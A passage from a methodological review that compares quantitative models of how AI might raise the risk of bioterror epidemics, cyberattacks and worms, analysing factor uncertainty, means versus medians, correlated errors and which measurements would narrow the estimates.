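| Clymer and colleagues (AI safeguards) | Months of work by a novice, at least two weeks | Experts estimate attempts per year | None, as the curve covers the whole attempt | Fixed number of independent attempts a year | Expected yearly harm with and without an assistant | Red teams can test the safeguards, but not the rate |
| Righetti (lone-attacker epidemics) | At least one month of work in a year | Education statistics and a radicalization rate | Separate factors for operations and spread | Product of factors for each of three groups | Annual probability and deaths | Years without an epidemic give an upper bound |
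| Murray and colleagues (cyberattacks) | One attack on one target | Threat reports and expert judgement | None, as success covers every stage | Average attacks times chance of success | Expected yearly damage | Ransom payments, for ransomware |
| Halstead and Righetti (worms) | Three months of full-time work, in their survey | Judgement about five classes of attacker | None beyond the class's capability | First major worm of the year | Annual probability and damage | Too few worms |
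| Anterola and colleagues (cyber thresholds) | One attack attempt | None, only a volume of attempts | Chain of conditional steps | Expected harm summed over attack types | Yearly harm added by AI | Loss surveys, for the total |
| DHS (bioterrorism) | One attempted attack | Experts estimate attack frequency | Later stages of an event tree | Poisson process | Ranking without a rate | None |

Only the models of frequent crime produce totals that anyone can compare with records. For the other models, the best substitute is to ask how wrong each input could be and how much that error would change the result.

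### Uncertain factors and movable factors

The rate is the product of the factors, so doubling any one of them doubles the rate. No factor matters more than another in the equation, but they differ in how well we know them and how much an AI system could change them.

Righetti's model shows both differences because it gives a 90% credible interval for every factor. The model divides potential attackers into three groups. For one of them, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), the yearly rate of epidemics is the product of five factors:

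- **Graduates:** the number who could afford the equipment.
- **Laboratory success:** the chance of making a virus in a working laboratory.
- **Operational success:** the chance that someone who can do so also overcomes obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police.
- **Radicalization:** the share who try in a given year.
- **Escalation:** the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people.

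In the rate equation, graduates times radicalization is N × k, laboratory success is p, and the other two factors make up b.

| Factor | 90% interval | Highest ÷ lowest | Share of uncertainty | Change in the main AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 10–40 million | 4 | 4.5% | none |
| Laboratory success | 0.1–4% | 40 | 32% | × 11 |
| Operational success | 10–70% | 7 | 9% | none |
| Radicalization, per million people a year | 0.003–0.3 | 100 | 50% | × 2 |
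| Escalation | 10–40% | 4 | 4.5% | none |

Radicalization accounts for half the uncertainty about the rate. But in Righetti's main AI scenario, the graduates' rate rises 22-fold, and laboratory success accounts for 78% of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

Some factors also have more room to rise. Operational success is about 26%, so perfect help could at most quadruple it. Laboratory success, at about 1%, could rise a hundredfold, and radicalization is so rare that it has no practical ceiling. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, the estimate stayed below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only their radicalization rate, to one per million, kept the estimate below 33,000, but raising both brought it to more than 100,000.

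Which factor matters most also depends on who is likely to attack. Righetti's point estimates imply that people with a doctorate in laboratory biology contribute nearly four times as much to the rate without AI as STEM graduates do, but that in the AI scenario the graduates contribute about three times as much as the doctorate holders. A better estimate of graduates' laboratory success would therefore improve our estimate of today's risk only a little, but our estimate of the risk with AI a lot. In the AI scenario, the number of people capable of making a virus also rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than someone with a doctorate.

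### Adding up the uncertainty

The shares in the table are based on the assumptions that errors in the five factors are independent and that each factor is log-normal, meaning its logarithm follows a normal distribution. The shares are approximate because Righetti uses beta distributions for the probabilities, which keeps them below 100%.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and the variances of independent errors add. A 90% interval covers 3.29 standard deviations of a normal distribution, so the standard deviation of a factor's logarithm is

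σ = ln(highest ÷ lowest) / 3.29

For radicalization, the standard deviation σ is ln 100 / 3.29, or 1.40, and the variance σ² is 1.96. The five variances add up to 3.92, so radicalization contributes half. The standard deviation of ln λ is √3.92, or 1.98, and the 90% interval for the rate spans a factor of e^(3.29 × 1.98), or about 675. Multiplying the five ranges together would give 448,000, but the rate would reach the ends of that wider range only if all five factors were at the bottom of their intervals at once, or all at the top.

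When the factors are grouped as in the rate equation, N × k accounts for 54.5% of the variance, p for 32% and b for 13.5%. These shares measure the uncertainty Righetti stated, which may differ from the uncertainty the evidence justifies. Righetti lists the chance that a virus would spread (escalation) as one of the points where evidence is weakest, and survey answers on a closely related question clustered around high and low values with little between them. Yet escalation has one of the narrowest intervals. If that interval ran from 1% to 40%, escalation's share of the variance would rise from 4.5% to 25%, and the interval for the rate would span a factor of nearly 1,600.

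If the output is deaths rather than epidemics, the model has a sixth factor, deaths per epidemic. Its interval runs from 100,000 to 10 million, also a factor of 100. Radicalization and deaths per epidemic would then each contribute a third of the variance, and laboratory success would contribute 21%.

### Mean or median

When uncertainty is this large, a "best estimate" depends heavily on whether it is the median or the mean. The median of the graduates' rate is 0.0002 epidemics a year, or one in 5,000 years. The mean of a log-normal distribution is e^(σ²/2) times its median. Here that factor is 7.1, so the mean rate is 0.0014 a year, or one in 700 years.

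The mean is the right input for expected harm because expected harm is an average. But 84% of the distribution lies below the mean, and rates above the 90% interval contribute 63% of its value. The mean therefore depends mostly on the shape of a tail that the interval doesn't describe. An estimate should give both the mean and the interval, and label each.

Righetti's headline figures show why it matters whether a number is a mean or a median. The summary table gives an annual probability of 0.15%, 2.5 million deaths per epidemic and 2,000 expected deaths a year, but multiplying the first two numbers gives 3,750. The 2,000 is probably a median, as Righetti calls it elsewhere, whereas 2.5 million is close to the mean of a log-normal distribution with an interval from 100,000 to 10 million. The median of that distribution is only one million.

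The interval for yearly deaths without AI runs from 146 to 35,000. If the distribution is roughly log-normal, its mean is about 8,000 deaths a year, or four times its median. The same calculation for the AI scenario gives a mean of about 58,000, compared with a median of 14,000. AI then adds about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of the published 12,000. At the value Righetti places on a life, the added harm rises from about $100 billion to more than $400 billion a year.

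### Averaging over an uncertain rate

The annual probability raises a similar problem. Suppose the median of λ is 0.2 events per year and its 90% interval runs from 0.02 to 1.8, which was the result of threefold uncertainty in each of the four factors. There are three ways to calculate the chance of at least one event next year:

| Calculation | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| Insert the median rate, 0.2 | 18% |
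| Insert the mean rate, 0.49 | 39% |
| Calculate 1 − e^(−λ) for every possible rate, then average | 27% |

The last is correct. Using the mean rate overstates the probability because very high rates can raise the mean without limit, while the annual probability can't exceed 100%. A rate of ten events a year adds twice as much to the mean as a rate of five, but both make at least one event almost certain.

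For rare events, the difference nearly disappears. Averaging the annual probability over the graduates' rate gives 0.139%, and using the mean rate gives 0.143%. An analyst can therefore use the mean rate for epidemics but should average the probabilities for cyberattacks that happen every few years.

### Errors that move together

All these calculations assume that errors in the factors are independent. That assumption is doubtful for laboratory success and radicalization, since several experts told Righetti that people more likely to succeed might also be more likely to try. If so, an analyst who underestimates how easy the laboratory work is will probably underestimate the number of attempts too.

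Correlation between two errors adds 2ρσ₁σ₂ to the variance of ln λ, where ρ is the correlation and σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations. This is how a correlation between laboratory success and radicalization changes the result:

| Correlation | 90% interval for the rate, highest ÷ lowest | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 155 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 675 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 | 16 |

Correlation between the errors in the factors barely affects the median, but a positive correlation more than doubles the mean. An analyst who samples each factor independently in a simulation will therefore underestimate expected harm if the errors are positively correlated.

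Righetti estimates operational success only for people who would succeed in the laboratory. This corrects the central estimate but doesn't account for mistakes Righetti might make about several factors at once.

Several groups of actors can also share the same errors. Righetti's published interval for all three groups together runs from 0.02% to 1.4% a year, a factor of 70. This is much narrower than the interval for graduates alone because independent errors partly cancel when the groups' rates are added. But if Righetti has underestimated radicalization among graduates, the estimate for doctorate holders may well be too low for the same reason. If the groups' errors were perfectly correlated, the total would be about as uncertain as a single group's rate, with an interval spanning a factor of several hundred.

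### Why no factor stands out in the cyber models

Murray and colleagues measured the same kind of sensitivity with Borgonovo's delta, an index of how much learning a factor's value changes the distribution of total risk. In their nine cyber models, the number of actors, the attacks per actor, the chance of success and the damage per attack contributed similarly to the uncertainty in total risk.

When a model's factors are equally uncertain, research on a single factor helps little. In the ransomware example, each of the four factors could be half or double the estimate, so the interval for expected damage spans a factor of 16. Learning one factor exactly would reduce this to 11, and learning two would reduce it to 7. In Righetti's model for graduates, by contrast, learning the radicalization rate alone would reduce the interval from a factor of 675 to 100.

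The two results aren't fully comparable because the models divide the problem differently. Murray and colleagues combine every stage of an attack into one chance of success, while Righetti splits the equivalent chance into three factors. Splitting a factor gives each part a smaller share of the uncertainty, even if the total stays the same. The cyber models also include damage, which the shares for the rate of epidemics leave out.

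The teams also handle disagreement between experts differently. Righetti asked reviewers for intervals and takes the median of their lower bounds and the median of their upper bounds, which describes a typical reviewer's uncertainty. Murray and colleagues draw an expert at random in each run of the simulation, so the result includes the disagreement between experts. If three experts put a rate at 0.01–0.1, 0.1–1 and 1–10 events a year, the medians give an interval of 0.1–1, which spans a factor of ten. Drawing experts at random gives about 0.015–6.5, a factor of more than 400. The choice matters in practice because some of Righetti's 11 reviewers gave intervals that don't overlap.

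The human experts' estimates for ransomware were also very skewed, with the mean of total risk above the 75th percentile. In a log-normal distribution, that happens only if the 90% interval spans a factor of at least 85, far more than the factor of 16 in the example.

### The level of risk and the ratio with and without AI

The ratio between the rates of harmful events with and without AI can be estimated much more accurately than the number of events a year, because dividing one rate by the other cancels errors in the factors that AI doesn't change. In Righetti's results, replacing medians with means quadruples the estimated deaths in both scenarios, but the ratio stays at about seven.

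The number of additional events also depends on the existing rate. Even if we knew for certain that AI triples the graduates' chance of success, it would add twice the existing rate, which could be anything from 0.000015 to 0.01 epidemics a year. A company that wants to know whether its system makes attacks more likely needs only the ratio, but one that has promised to keep added harm below a number of deaths or dollars also needs the existing rate.

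In Clymer and colleagues' model, the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel in the ratio, but the effort distribution doesn't, because it determines which parts of the two success curves count most. So errors about how long people persist don't cancel, and neither do errors about how attackers respond to better odds.

In the invented example of AI safeguards, novices make 20 attempts a year and use AI only when it helps, and safeguards delay them by 1.5 months. The last row replaces the invented stopping times with Righetti's estimate, based on past plots and a survey, that about half of the remaining would-be attackers give up each time the duration doubles after the first month.

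| How long actors persist | Events a year without AI | Ratio, AI without safeguards | Ratio, AI with safeguards | Events AI adds with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month on average | 0.04 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.005 |
| 3 months on average | 0.11 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.056 |
| 12 months on average | 0.33 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| Half give up with each doubling | 0.15 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.055 |

Across the first three rows, the ratio with safeguards varies by less than a factor of 1.4, while the number of added events varies by a factor of 36. A company that knows little about persistence could therefore estimate the ratio fairly well but have almost no idea how many events would be added.

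Published error bars don't always show which kind of uncertainty they represent. Murray and colleagues divide the range of possible risks with AI by the average risk without it. Suppose AI exactly doubles the rate, but the number of attackers is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction. The ratio is then 2 with no uncertainty, but error bars calculated this way would run from 1.0 to 2.5. To find the uncertainty of the ratio, an analyst should draw the shared factors once in each run, use those values for both rates, and divide the rate with AI by the rate without it.

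How analysts question experts can also distort the ratio. Murray and colleagues asked for the value of each factor with AI, and one expert gave a third of the value without it, apparently because they had ignored the baseline. Experts are less likely to make this mistake when asked how many times higher or lower the factor would be with AI.

### Which measurements would help most

A factor's share of the uncertainty is the most that research on it could remove, and some factors are much harder to measure than others. Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find where additional evaluations would help most. For Righetti's graduates, these are the gains from some possible measurements:

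| New information | 90% interval for the rate, highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|
| None | 675 |
| Graduates or escalation known exactly | 580 |
| Operational success known exactly | 500 |
| Laboratory success known within a range of 5 | 270 |
| Laboratory success known exactly | 215 |
| Radicalization known within a range of 10 | 175 |
| Radicalization known exactly | 100 |
| Laboratory success within 5 and radicalization within 10 | 50 |

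Better records of attempts would help most, but Righetti expects radicalization to be harder to estimate than the other factors. Security agencies may be able to estimate it better than outside researchers because they know of cases that never became public. They would still have to judge which past plotters would have tried to start an epidemic if they could.

Laboratory trials are more practical, and even a small one provides most of the benefit of knowing the level. Five successes among 76 people, as in the internet group of the 2025 trial, narrow the success rate for that task to about a fivefold range. That would reduce the interval for the epidemic rate to a 270-fold range, close to the 215-fold range that perfect knowledge of the level would give. Estimating the ratio takes far more data. A trial would need about 44 successes in each group to estimate it within a factor of 1.5 in either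 direction with 95% confidence, which means more than 700 people per group at success rates around 6%.

A longer trial may be even more useful than a larger one. In a survey that Righetti used, the median forecast of a STEM graduate's chance of making a virus was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Righetti combines this effort-response curve with estimates of how long people would persist, and calculates that 85% of successes would come from people who work for at least six months. The 2025 trial covered about one month of full-time work. Extrapolating from one month to a year would widen the range of five again, perhaps by a lot.

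For ransomware, the most useful data for estimating the level are complete records of payments, because they test the product of all the factors at once. Estimating the ratio requires experiments that compare attacks with and without AI, and Murray and colleagues point out that some of these experiments are impossible. For example, nobody can run a realistic trial in which a leading state's spies attack a government.

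For the safety case, more red-teaming would improve the estimate of how much time safeguards add for attackers, but that input is already the best measured. Evidence about how long attackers persist would do more to narrow the estimate of added harm, and historical case studies can supply some of it without access to an AI system. Righetti estimates that 8% of attackers who put in at least a month continue for a year, with an interval of 2% to 30%. The top of that range implies almost four times as many long attempts as the central estimate.

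For worms, the first priority should be evidence about whether criminal groups would release one. The estimates of their willingness ranged from 4% to 90%, and no test of an AI system's capabilities can narrow that range.
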